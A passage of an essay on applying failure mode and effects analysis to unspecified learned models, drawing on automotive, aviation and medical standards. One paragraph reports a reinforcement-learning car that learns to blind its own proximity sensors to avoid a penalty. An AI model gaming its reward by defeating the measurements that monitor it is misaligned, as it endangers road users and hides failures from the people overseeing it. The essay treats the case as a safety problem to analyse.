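# What Counts as a Failure Mode of a Learned Model That Has No Specification

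## What a failure mode is, and what a learned model lacks

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out, before a product goes into service, how each of its parts could fail and what would follow. For each item in the design, a team records on a worksheet what the item is for, how it could stop doing that, why, and with what consequences. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic engineering, first published a procedure for FMEA in 1985 and revised it in 2006 and 2018. In the current edition, IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), the purpose is to establish "how items or processes might fail to perform their function".

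The method therefore needs a function to start from. Most machine parts have a written one, with figures, but a neural network that has learned its behaviour from examples usually doesn't, at least not in the detail an FMEA expects. The analyst then has to decide what would count as a failure before listing any.

### The worksheet

The earlier edition, IEC's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), defines a failure as the "termination of the ability of an item to perform a required function". It defines a failure mode as the manner in which the item fails, and a failure effect as what the failure mode does to the item's operation, function or status. Whether an item has failed therefore depends on what is required of it. A pump that turns smoothly and moves 50 litres a minute has failed if the system needs 80, but not if it needs 40.

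Pumps are the worked example in *TM 5-698-4*, a US Army manual for managers of military facilities that must hardly ever lose power or cooling. A pump there has three functional failure modes: it moves no water, it moves more than the system requires, or it moves less. The causes include loss of power, a failed motor, the wrong voltage at the motor and a degraded pump. The team then follows each failure mode through to its effect on the building and gives it three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity rates the harm that the effect does. Occurrence rates how often the failure comes about. Detection rates how hard the failure is to catch in time, so that a 10 means that almost nobody would notice. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000, and the team usually starts with the rows where it is highest. Two rows for a cooling-water pump might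 look like this, with scores invented for the illustration:

| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves no water | Loss of power to the motor | Chiller shuts down and the room overheats | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Moves less water than required | Worn impeller | Room temperature creeps above its limit | 6 | 5 | 6 | 180 |

The worn impeller scores higher than the dead pump, even though a dead pump is worse, because wear is common and slow to show. The scores only show order, so a score of 180 does not mean five times the risk of a score of 36.

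Even for a pump, people have to decide what counts as failure. The Army instructs analysts to identify the conditions that constitute failure before the analysis begins, and the customer must approve the ground rules. For a pump, this decision is easy, and people can then check for failure with a flow meter. The occurrence score still depends on the decision, because a team can rate how often something happens only after agreeing which events to count.

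The worksheet also repeats at each level of a system. If a winding breaks in the electric motor that drives the pump, the winding's failure mode is an open circuit, and the effect is that the motor does not turn. One level up, "does not turn" is the motor's failure mode and the open winding is the cause. One level further up, the pump moves no water, and the cause is the motor. BSI's *Analysis techniques for system reliability* (2006), the British edition of the IEC standard, gives the general rule that a failure effect at a lower level may be a failure cause for the item above. A cause at one level is therefore a failure mode at the level below.

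The rule holds only for proximate causes. A Norwegian teaching text, *Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis*, separates these, such as a defective bearing in the pump, from root causes, such as bad maintenance or inadequate design. Bad maintenance is not the failure mode of any part further down the hierarchy.

### Fault, error and failure

Computing has its own vocabulary for failure, and most later writing on the safety of learned models borrows from it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) starts with the service a system delivers, meaning its behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's total state,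 hidden or visible to users, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose a programmer types "less than" where "less than or equal to" belongs. This fault stays dormant until an input arrives for which the difference matters. That input activates the fault and puts a wrong number in memory, which is the error. If another line of code overwrites the number before anything uses it, no failure follows. If the number reaches the component's output, the component has failed, and its failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The chain then starts again one level up, much as the open winding became the cause of the motor's failure.

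Avižienis and colleagues judged failure against a system's function, not against the document that describes it, so a specification can itself be wrong. A component can comply with every line of its specification and still deliver something its users cannot accept. The fault is then in the specification, because its writers either left something out or included something mistaken. Avižienis and colleagues accepted that failures can be "subjective and disputable", since people may recognise them only afterwards, from their consequences. A specification can also ask for too much. Their example is the planned replacement of the American air traffic control system, which was originally limited to 3 seconds of complete outage a year. A new contract in 1994 changed the limit to 5 minutes.

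This scheme doesn't require a good document, but somebody has to know the function well enough to see when the document misstates it.

### A training set in place of a specification

A car might use a neural network to detect stop signs. The network receives each frame from the car's forward camera and returns a box around each stop sign it detects, with a confidence score. A separate program brakes the car when the score is high enough. The developers trained the detector on photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the signs, but nobody has written a rule that specifies, for every frame the camera could record, which boxes the detector should return.

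In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) describe two ways to specify a program. An extensional specification gives the output for each input, and an intensional one gives the rules or methods by which the program must compute. Verification compares the program's behaviour with the specification, while validation checks that the specification captures what the people concerned want. Developers of a learned model choose a data set and a training objective, from which the specification follows by induction, without fully writing either kind of specification themselves. Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?"

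Let *X* be the set of all frames that the camera could produce. A complete extensional specification would be a function *S* that gives the set *S*(*x*) of acceptable outputs for each frame *x* in *X*, and the detector *f* would be wrong at *x* exactly when *f*(*x*) lies outside *S*(*x*). A training set of *n* labelled frames fixes *S* at *n* points and leaves it undefined elsewhere. A one-megapixel colour camera with 256 levels per colour channel has 256 to the power of 3,000,000 possible frames, a number with more than seven million digits. Most of those frames are noise that no lens would record, but even a billion photographs would be a negligible share of the rest.

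The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes current practice in much the same way. It lists FMEA among the basic tools for building safety-critical systems, along with hazard analysis, redundancy and rigorous testing. These tools assume that each component has a written functional specification. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, and it "will always be incomplete". Developers fill the gaps by assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between their labels. This is reasonable for a sign photographed at 35 metres when the training set has the same sign at 30 and 40, but it is hard to say what it means for a frame halfway between a stop sign and a red advertising board.

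Training examples can be ambiguous or wrong as well as incomplete. The same experts mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If nearly every bear in the training photographs stands in snow, the rules "bear" and "snow" fit the photographs about equally well, and nothing in the data shows which one the developers meant. Labellers also make mistakes, such as leaving out a box, drawing it in the wrong place or attaching the wrong class. Avižienis and colleagues would call such a mistake a specification fault. A detector that reproduces it conforms to its examples but fails at its function.

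The National Academies volume also has two rows of stop-sign photographs, the lower one taken in much harsher conditions. A system trained on the upper row would have difficulty with the lower, though a human driver would still know the right answer for many of those images. People want more from the detector than its training set records, which is why it makes sense to talk about failure when no specification exists. The person doing the FMEA therefore has to use judgment to decide what else the detector should do.

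ISO 26262, carmakers' main safety standard, assumes that a specification exists. It covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles and follows the "V model", in which engineers refine requirements step by step into code and then test each step against the one it came from. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found that using a training set in place of a specification violates that assumption. Training can't replace the missing check, because it fits the model to the training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the algorithm. A top-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" is abstract, but engineers can state it completely and trace it to a hazard. They can also write detailed requirements for the data and check the data against them. The gap is between the requirement that names the task and the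 images on which the model must perform it.

Salay and colleagues cite Spanfelner and co-authors, who assessed ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems and suggested that functions that depend on perceiving the environment may be inherently unspecifiable. They ask, for example, how one would specify recognising a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues add that a car moves about in a human world, so it has to sort what its sensors record into human categories. There is evidence that rules, such as necessary and sufficient conditions, capture these categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. If so, more effort may not complete the specification, and machine learning may be the only way to build the function. For such cases, Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard no longer require a complete specification and instead require partial rules where engineers can write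 them.

The stop sign is a partial counterexample, because road authorities prescribe its shape, colour and lettering. But those regulations describe a metal plate, and the detector receives pixels. They do not cover a plate half hidden by a branch, a sign on the back of a lorry or the reflection of a sign in a shop window. The argument is therefore weaker for the category "stop sign" but just as strong for the step from image to answer. It also relies on nobody having managed to write such a rule so far, which does not prove that no rule exists. For FMEA the difference hardly matters, since the team needs the rule when it fills in the worksheet.

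*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), a paper from the car supplier DENSO, identifies four things that engineers expect of a component and that learned models lack: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability, and robustness to small disturbances of the input. The three engineers compared this list with SQuARE, a family of international standards for system and software quality, and found that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness had the greatest impact on conventional quality models. They made the comparison on paper and did not measure any loss of quality, but their result agrees with what Salay and colleagues found in a different standard.

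Their remedy was to treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers would decide in advance which conditions the test data must represent, and in what proportions, such as 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. They would also state the performance they need in each condition. They pointed out that developers commonly split one pool of data into training and test sets, so the two sets resemble each other, but how they relate to what the car will meet on the road is unknown. A specified test set would still be a finite list of examples, but somebody would have chosen it deliberately, and a customer could dispute it.

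Two features of FMEA are especially hard to apply to a learned model. Salay and colleagues argued that the failure analysis of a learned component needs no new treatment, because every fault in it, whether in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set, leads to the same kind of failure, "an incorrect output for some input", and most software fails in that way too. That is true as far as it goes, but it assumes a definition of "incorrect", which the missing specification would have provided. FMEA also works through successive levels of components. The pump contained a motor and the motor a winding, each with its own function, but nobody assigned a function to any of the detector's layers of numerical weights. Salay and colleagues warned that even when engineers can interpret parts of a trained network as distinct units, a slightly different training set can rearrange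 them arbitrarily. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component as atomic when nobody can discern its inner structure or is interested in it, and for the purposes of a worksheet the detector is close to atomic.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour ...". If a stray particle flips a bit in a car's memory, corrupts one of the sign detector's weights, and the detector stops reporting signs, that is a malfunction, and the standard gives extensive guidance on it. But the detector can also miss a sign when the memory, processor and code all work correctly, for example because the sun is low behind the sign and the training set held few such frames. In that case the detector is behaving as its training disposed it to, and a technician inspecting the car would find nothing to repair.

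IEC's 2006 definition of failure as the termination of an ability fits this missed sign badly, because the detector never had the ability to find signs against a low sun. The same document's definition of a fault fits better, since a fault is a state of being unable to perform a required function and may exist without any earlier failure. Whether the low-sun miss goes into the worksheet can therefore depend on which definition the analyst reads first.

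A second road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers the gap. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023), a Siemens case study, compares the two approaches. Functional safety concentrates on random hardware faults and systematic software faults, and it extends the chain from Avižienis and colleagues beyond the failure to a hazard and then an accident. SOTIF concerns hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, which are limitations of the intended function or its implementation. Its chain begins with a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. For the detector, low sun is the triggering condition, weakness against glare is the functional insufficiency, the missed sign is the hazardous behaviour, and a car driving into a junction without stopping is the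 hazard.

The two chains are more alike than their terms suggest. Avižienis and colleagues already used the term "activation pattern" for an input that activates a dormant fault, and they counted mistakes made during development as faults. By their definitions, the training set's thin coverage of low sun could count as a dormant development fault, and the glare as its activation pattern. The standards define faults more narrowly, which matters in practice because a team that looks only for things that break will never list the glare. Harm without malfunction can also arise outside perception. Salay and colleagues described drivers who stop watching the road because they overrate the automation, and in 2017 they called for a broader definition of hazard that would include such cases.

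Zeller tried to handle both kinds of trouble in one analysis. His test case was a small rover with automatic braking, which measured distance by ultrasound and detected pedestrians with a camera and a neural network. He combined each insufficiency with its triggering conditions into a single entry, called a deficiency, and placed these entries alongside ordinary failures in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to combinations of causes. He judged the method feasible but was unsure that the merged entry is always appropriate. He also listed the lack of any approach for quantifying deficiencies as an open point. In FMEA, the missing number is the occurrence score. Engineers have records of how often bearings wear out, but nothing comparable existed for how often a network will meet glare that it cannot handle.

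In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), a Publicly Available Specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It keeps the division between malfunction and insufficiency. For malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system, it adapts or extends the relevant clauses of ISO 26262, and for functional insufficiencies, it extends the concepts of ISO 21448. It also adds a causal model of where insufficiencies in an AI system come from, which engineers use to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

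ISO/PAS 8800 has a wider scope than ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on the vehicle's awareness of its situation. For example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance, but ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on how a project team can build its own argument that its system is safe. Its drafters concluded that AI has too many applications, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on what would make the remaining risk acceptably low. They also left out hazard analysis, which stays with the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers would tell a team working on the stop-sign detector that the hazard is a car entering a junction without stopping, and the team would have to work out for itself how well the detector must perform to keep that acceptably rare.

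## The view that a trained model cannot fail

When the developers of the stop-sign detector finish training it, they freeze its weights and copy them into every car. From then on the detector computes one fixed function. If it misses a sign in a particular frame today, it would have missed the same sign in the same frame on the day the developers froze the weights, and it will miss it in ten years, because weights don't corrode or wear. One group of engineers and philosophers concludes that the detector does not fail on the road. On their view, the miss is either an output the developers accepted, which makes it part of the design, or one they overlooked, which makes it an error in development.

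### Software as pure design

The argument is older than machine learning. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) summarizes the theory as "Virtual gears do not require lubrication". On this view, a bug found after years of use was a flaw in the original design or implementation, and ideally testing would have removed it.

The blog Entropic Thoughts applies this view to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software killed three patients and injured three others between 1985 and 1987. An operator who typed fast enough could switch on a high-power beam. The blogger describes this as something the design allowed rather than a random failure, since anyone could reproduce it. That is an odd way to describe a fatal accident, but it is useful because a hospital that swapped its machine for an identical one would have been no safer.

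Safety engineers make a similar distinction between random and systematic failures. A seized pump bearing is a random failure in the sense that nobody can predict which bearing will seize next or when, and a new bearing restores the pump. IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, defines a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause, which engineers can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar (reprinted in Ladkin 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). A sign missed against low sun fits this definition, because a new computer running the same model would miss it too, whereas retraining might help. Under the standard, this is still a failure, so the claim that software cannot fail at all is a stronger one.

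The stronger claim shifts attention from the program to whoever decided what it should do. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson: "Software-related accidents are usually caused by flawed requirements".

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, worked the claim out in detail. They distinguish a type, such as a model of camera, from its tokens, the individual cameras, and they define three ways in which something can malfunction:

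- A token dysfunctions if and only if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than one may justifiably expect of tokens of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth, which usually starts the engine but sometimes doesn't, is dysfunctional.
- A token misfunctions if and only if using it has a specific side effect, the side effect gives people a reason not to use it, and normal tokens of the type don't have that side effect. A camera can take good pictures and still overheat.
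- A type misfunctions if and only if its tokens typically have such a side effect, people therefore have a reason not to use them, and a comparable type with the same function could in principle exist without it. One gas range scorched kitchen floors because its maker had fitted no adequate heat shield.

For software, the type is the compiled program and each installed copy is a token. All copies contain the same instructions, so none can be less reliable than the others unless the hardware is at fault, and a copy cannot dysfunction. It cannot misfunction either, because there are no normal copies for it to differ from. For example, a 2008 patch for the online game EVE Online stopped several thousand computers from starting because one of its files had the same name as the operating system's start-up file, and every copy of the patch had that flaw. A software type can misfunction, but only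 by comparison with another type that does the same job without the side effect. Floridi and colleagues doubted that even this is a genuine misfunction, since it always reduces to errors in design or specification.

Every car's stop-sign detector has the same weights, so no copy is worse than the rest. If the detector makes the car brake for red advertising boards and a rival product does not, the type arguably misfunctions in the loose sense. A missed sign is harder to place in this scheme, because it is a failure to do the job rather than a side effect, and dysfunction applies only to tokens. Floridi and colleagues call a type that does its job badly "badly designed", like a ballpoint pen that writes poorly on most kinds of paper.

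An example from Floridi and colleagues shows where this stops working for a learned model. A programmer intends to compute *x* × *y* but writes a program that computes *x* + *y*. They judge each copy of the program against *x* + *y*, which it computes perfectly, and put the error in the design. This is reasonable because everyone knows that the programmer meant multiplication and can point to the wrong character. Nobody typed a wrong character in the detector, and for most frames nobody wrote down the intended answer. If engineers judge the detector against the function it computes, every output is right, including one that sends a car into a junction. If they judge it against what the developers wanted, they need the missing specification.

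In *Can't Software Malfunction?*, de Haas and Houkes (2025) respond directly to the claim that software cannot malfunction. They reject its assumptions that an engineer has complete control over a machine's behaviour through the software and that software is a self-contained unit. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and tools are involved in making and running it. Its performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error.

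Developers have even less control over a learned model, because the training procedure sets its weights. This weakens the "development error" half of the argument, because there may be no step at which a competent person did something wrong. It does not prove that the model has failed, because someone could still say that the developers took a risk and that the missed sign was part of that risk.

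### Whether a fixed function can have a failure rate

Anyone who holds that software cannot fail will also refuse to give it a failure rate, and therefore an occurrence score. RTCA/DO-178C, the standard aircraft makers use to develop airborne software, takes this position. It grades software by how much rigour developers must apply and warns that working to a grade "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". IEC 61508, by contrast, accepts statistical testing.

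Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C. Many reliability models assume that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, and that the chance of success never changes. Daniels and Tudor accept the first assumption for the sake of argument, though they grant that it is not always easy to tell whether an output is correct. They reject the second in most cases, because programs store information between runs. A program with a 16-bit counter can run correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero.

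The environment also changes. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour each is also a different test from running one copy for a million hours. Even if the assumptions held, the evidence would be hard to collect, since IEC 61508 suggests 4.6 billion failure-free hours for its most demanding level.

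Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood give the usual reply in a 2016 paper, which Daniels and Tudor quote and reject. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances recur. But nobody knows when the next such input will arrive, so the failures form a random process even though the program is deterministic.

Let *W* be the set of frames on which the detector's output is wrong, which is fixed once the developers freeze the weights. Let *D* be the probability distribution of the frames that cars encounter in use. The failure rate is the probability that a frame drawn from *D* falls in *W*. The detector therefore has a failure rate even though it is deterministic, and that rate can change with *D* while the weights stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses 20% of signs against low sun and 0.1%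 of all others. If 2% of approaches to a sign are into low sun, it misses about 0.5% of signs. If 10% are, it misses about 2.1%, about four times as many.

This answers the objection that a deterministic component can't have a rate, but it only partly answers Daniels and Tudor. Their point about stored information doesn't apply to a detector that handles each frame separately, and they allow that the coin-toss model might suit a simple interlock that stores nothing. Their point about the environment does apply, since a rate measured in July is weak evidence of the rate in December. Computing the rate also requires knowing which frames belong in *W*, a difficulty that Daniels and Tudor set aside.

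Ladkin's 2024 paper is only indirectly relevant to the view that a trained model cannot fail. Ladkin criticizes ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, mainly because it describes an AI system as an algorithm that queries a model, a description that does not fit adaptive flight controllers. He says that engineers could in theory evaluate machine-learned software statistically, but that such methods are controversial for safety-related software. He also says that to trace a hazard to a model, engineers must know what queries it will receive and whether it is accurate on them. They need that knowledge whether or not they call a wrong answer a failure.

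### The dispute in aviation

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have run a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main task is to write a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that regulators could accept as a way of showing that equipment containing a learned model complies with the rules. In an August 2023 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that a controversy had emerged over whether such a model has failure modes and failure rates. Opinion was divided as it had been over conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted in its proposed guidance that models have both, which Pai thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

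EASA has since published that guidance as Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in full in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and is general and robust enough. The requirement to find and correct errors could come from any software standard, but the phrase "a specified level of performance" allows a correct model to give some wrong outputs, so the regulator needs to know how many.

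Whether this is a contradiction depends on why EASA denies that software has a failure rate. If it does so because software is deterministic, Pai is right, since a frozen model is deterministic too. But if it does so because the requirements for ordinary software don't allow an occasional wrong answer, EASA can treat ordinary software and learned models differently.

The committee's own draft has the same mixture. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, states that a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It treats only supporting hardware, such as sensors and graphics processors, as subject to random failure. Yet the same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and acceptance of errors, so a model may count as correct even if some of its outputs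 are wrong.

People in the field disagree about whether models are deterministic. EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, write that a model's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". Earlier on the same mailing list, Ladkin (2019) questioned in *Failure Modes in ML* whether the failures of learned models have deterministic causes, because he doubted that anyone could determine the effect of rounding errors over trillions of calculations.

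Ladkin's doubt is about prediction, since a calculation can give the same result every time even if nobody can trace its rounding. A more practical problem is that developers train a model on one kind of computer and run it on another. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this can introduce small discrepancies, and EASA wants evidence that the transfer does not degrade the model. The fixed function is therefore the one that runs on the aircraft, which may differ slightly from the one the developers trained.

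SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but noted that the schedule could change. EUROCAE also lists a draft companion volume of supporting information, with a target date of June 2027. The first issue is to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. This restriction suits the "cannot fail" view, which does not apply to a model that keeps changing in use.

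### What goes on the worksheet

A team that accepts the view gives the network no row in its FMEA. It gives rows to the camera, the processor and the memory, and lists a weight corrupted by a stray particle under memory. If the network misses a sign in low sun, the team refers the problem to the people in charge of the training data. The team relies on development assurance, which means planning, reviewing and testing its work more rigorously when an error could do more harm. Aviation grades this rigour from A, for the most severe consequences, to E.

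Development assurance has a good record with ordinary software, but only for the step from requirements to code. According to Daniels and Tudor, in nearly 30 years no loss of an airliner in passenger service has been attributed to software that was developed under DO-178B or its successor and failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software met its requirements, but those requirements led to full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link. A learned model has few detailed requirements, so the record is poor evidence that the same method will work for it.

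Regulators are cautious too. EASA will at first accept no learned components at grades A or B, and the draft standard also goes no higher than grade C. The first case that the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed with an applicant involved a grade D function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that EASA sets objectives for developers but that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

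Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* starts from similar premises but gives different advice. He also holds that software does not fail at random, and that a frozen model repeats the same mistake on the same input. He concludes that mistakes are inevitable, and that designers should treat the model as an unreliable component that may get any prediction wrong.

He is also wary of using an accuracy figure as a failure rate. An obstacle detector on a driverless train could be right 99.99% of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users. Duplicating the detector wouldn't help, because copies make identical mistakes, and models trained on the same data tend to make similar ones. A second pump protects a building if a bearing seizes in the first, but a second copy of the stop-sign detector will miss the same sign in the glare.

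Kästner proposes adding safeguards to the system around the model. Driverless trains run on fenced track, platform doors open only when a train is there, and pressure sensors keep the train doors from trapping passengers even if the vision model is wrong. The car could carry a map of junctions and slow down at each one whether or not the model detects a sign.

To choose such protections, a team has to ask what happens when the model is wrong, as it would have done when filling in a worksheet row. The draft aviation standard leaves this question to the level above, where engineers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment of what would happen if the aircraft lost a function or the function went wrong. A car team that dropped the detector's row and had no such assessment would never give the missed sign a severity score.

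## The view that every wrong output is a failure

A team can include the missed sign in its worksheet by giving the detector its own row and counting every wrong output as a failure. The team then needs something to compare the outputs with. For the stop-sign detector, this is usually the boxes that people draw on the same frame, which engineers call the reference answer, or ground truth.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines *g*(*x*) as the one required response to an input *x*, and counts the model *f* as incorrect wherever *f*(*x*) differs from *g*(*x*). The detector's failure rate depends on *W*, the set of frames where they differ. Labels give *g* only for the labelled frames, but a partial rule can catch some wrong outputs on other frames. For example, Salay and colleagues suggest discarding any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall.

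### The single-failure-mode argument

Salay and colleagues came to this view through ISO 26262, which requires carmakers to use analyses such as FMEA to find out how faults lead to harmful failures. They asked whether learned components have any faults or failures that programmed ones lack, and argued as follows:

1. Some of the faults that researchers have listed for neural networks are ordinary software faults. If a neuron's connections change at random while the car is driving, the trouble is in the program that runs the network.
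2. Other faults do belong to machine learning, such as a poor network layout, learning algorithm or training set.
3. All that any of these faults can do is raise the error rate of the finished component. The component then fails in one way, by giving an incorrect output for some input.
4. Most software fails in that way too, so the failure analysis of a learned component is no different, and the standard's existing recommendations apply.

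The first two steps are sound, and they are useful in practice because engineers can build tools that look for training faults whatever the model is for. But a learned model also gives wrong outputs when nobody has made a mistake. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other companies, describes three kinds of error that are intrinsic to the method. The family of functions the designers chose may not contain the target function. The training set is only a sample, so the member of the family that fits it best may not be the best one overall. And the training algorithm may stop before it reaches even that member. For many wrong outputs, the team would therefore have no fault to enter in a worksheet's column for causes.

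The third step is weaker, because a fault can change which outputs are wrong without changing how many. Suppose the detector misses a sign in ten frames out of 10,000 and is right on the rest. Someone then carelessly relabels part of the training set and retrains the detector. The new version finds those ten signs but mistakes ten red advertising boards for signs. The error rate is the same, but a car using the old version drives into junctions, while a car using the new one brakes on an open road.

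The step also assumes that each output has a reference answer, which is not true of every learned component. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns from rewards and penalties instead of labelled examples. In the same 2017 paper, Salay and colleagues describe a car that is penalised for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is. They trace this to a fault in the reward function and conclude that the standard can handle it. That may be right, but each steering command might be acceptable on its own, so an engineer would have to look at the whole pattern of driving to see the failure.

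The fourth step is true of a component seen from outside, and part of the evidence comes from the same paper. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for testing and building single software components. Those that treat the component as a closed box, such as trying inputs at the edge of the permitted range, mostly apply to learned models unchanged. About 40% of the techniques do not apply at all, because they concern written code. An FMEA row for a whole component can also be written without seeing the code, so it should apply to learned models too.

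But by the same reasoning, a pump would have only one failure mode, the wrong flow for some demand. The US Army manual lists three, because moving no water, too little and too much have different effects on the building. So existing practice is to divide wrong outputs by their effects, and a team that listed only "incorrect output" would be departing from it.

### A worksheet for a medical imaging model

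Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, show what such a row looks like when somebody fills it in. They work in nuclear medicine at the university hospital in Bern, and they borrowed a method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine had published for radiation therapy. In their generic example, a scanner produces an image, a learned model marks organs or possible tumours on it, and a physician interprets the result and decides on treatment. For the model itself they entered one failure mode, "faulty model prediction", with three causes:

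| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

On their scales, an occurrence score of 1 means the failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and 10 means it happens in more than 5%, a rate labeled inevitable. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic. A detection score of 1 means the chance of the failure going unnoticed is below 0.01%, and 10 means it is above 20%.

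Hardware seldom breaks, and staff notice at once when it does, though the delay may harm the patient. A non-robust model can give wrong results after small changes in the input. Mercolli and colleagues had no information about the robustness of their imagined model, so they assumed it was not robust. It might overlook a tumour, and the clinic might then choose the wrong treatment without an experienced specialist having looked at the images. Improper input is data outside the range for which the model is valid, and they expected the result to look wrong to staff. They warned against reusing their scores in a real FMEA, since such scores are subjective and can vary widely, and they questioned whether multiplying the three scores is meaningful.

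The model's 240 is the highest RPN on their worksheet, ahead of 120 for human error in interpreting the results. They then drew a fault tree, in which a faulty output leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The clinic can therefore concentrate its checks on the physicians' review, and the model would get a lower detection score in a second round of the FMEA. An advantage of the single row is that nobody has to understand how the model works internally to do any of this.

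The scores also suggest that the row holds more than one failure mode. Severity rates an effect, and the worksheet lists the same effect, "faulty ML output", for all three causes. They should therefore share a severity score, but one has 8 and the others 5. Mercolli and colleagues seem to have pictured a different event for each cause: a delay, a missed tumour, and an output that is plainly wrong. They divided the failure mode after all, but in the column for causes.

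### Always failing

The occurrence score is a bigger problem. Delseny and colleagues write that the results of a learned component will "generally be 'erroneous'", because learning is statistical. They reserve the word "fault" for human actions and choices that could affect safety, such as starting training with every weight at zero. But if every departure from the reference answer is a failure, a useful model may be failing nearly all the time.

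In a second experiment, Mercolli and colleagues trained a network to outline the liver, using a published set of CT scans from 131 patients with liver tumours. On the test set it scored 0.857 on the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1. They judged that the model performed well. Hardly any of its outlines can have matched the human one exactly, though, so if every difference counted as a failure, its occurrence score would be 10, the same as for a model that outlined the wrong organ. They gave the non-robust model on their worksheet a 3, so they were evidently not counting every difference.

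Failures are easier to count when the answers are yes or no, but the failure rate depends on how often the model has to answer. Delseny and colleagues take a pedestrian detector that is wrong about one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where they assume one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once in 17 hours. In the countryside, where they assume one obstacle an hour, it fails once in 1,000 hours. Both rates are far above the limit of one in a billion per hour that regulators set for losing the flight controls of a large airliner. They would also change if the team counted single frames instead of whole encounters.

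The team cannot infer the error rate on the road from the training results either. Learning theory shows that, with high probability, the error rate on new data exceeds the rate on the training data by no more than roughly √(*V*/*N*), where *N* is the number of training examples and *V* measures the model's complexity. If *V* is 100,000, a margin of 0.00001 requires about a million billion training examples. Delseny and colleagues call this approach theoretically correct but practically intractable, although mathematicians have proved tighter bounds in some cases. The bound also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and a change of season can make that assumption false.

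### Tolerances and separate rows

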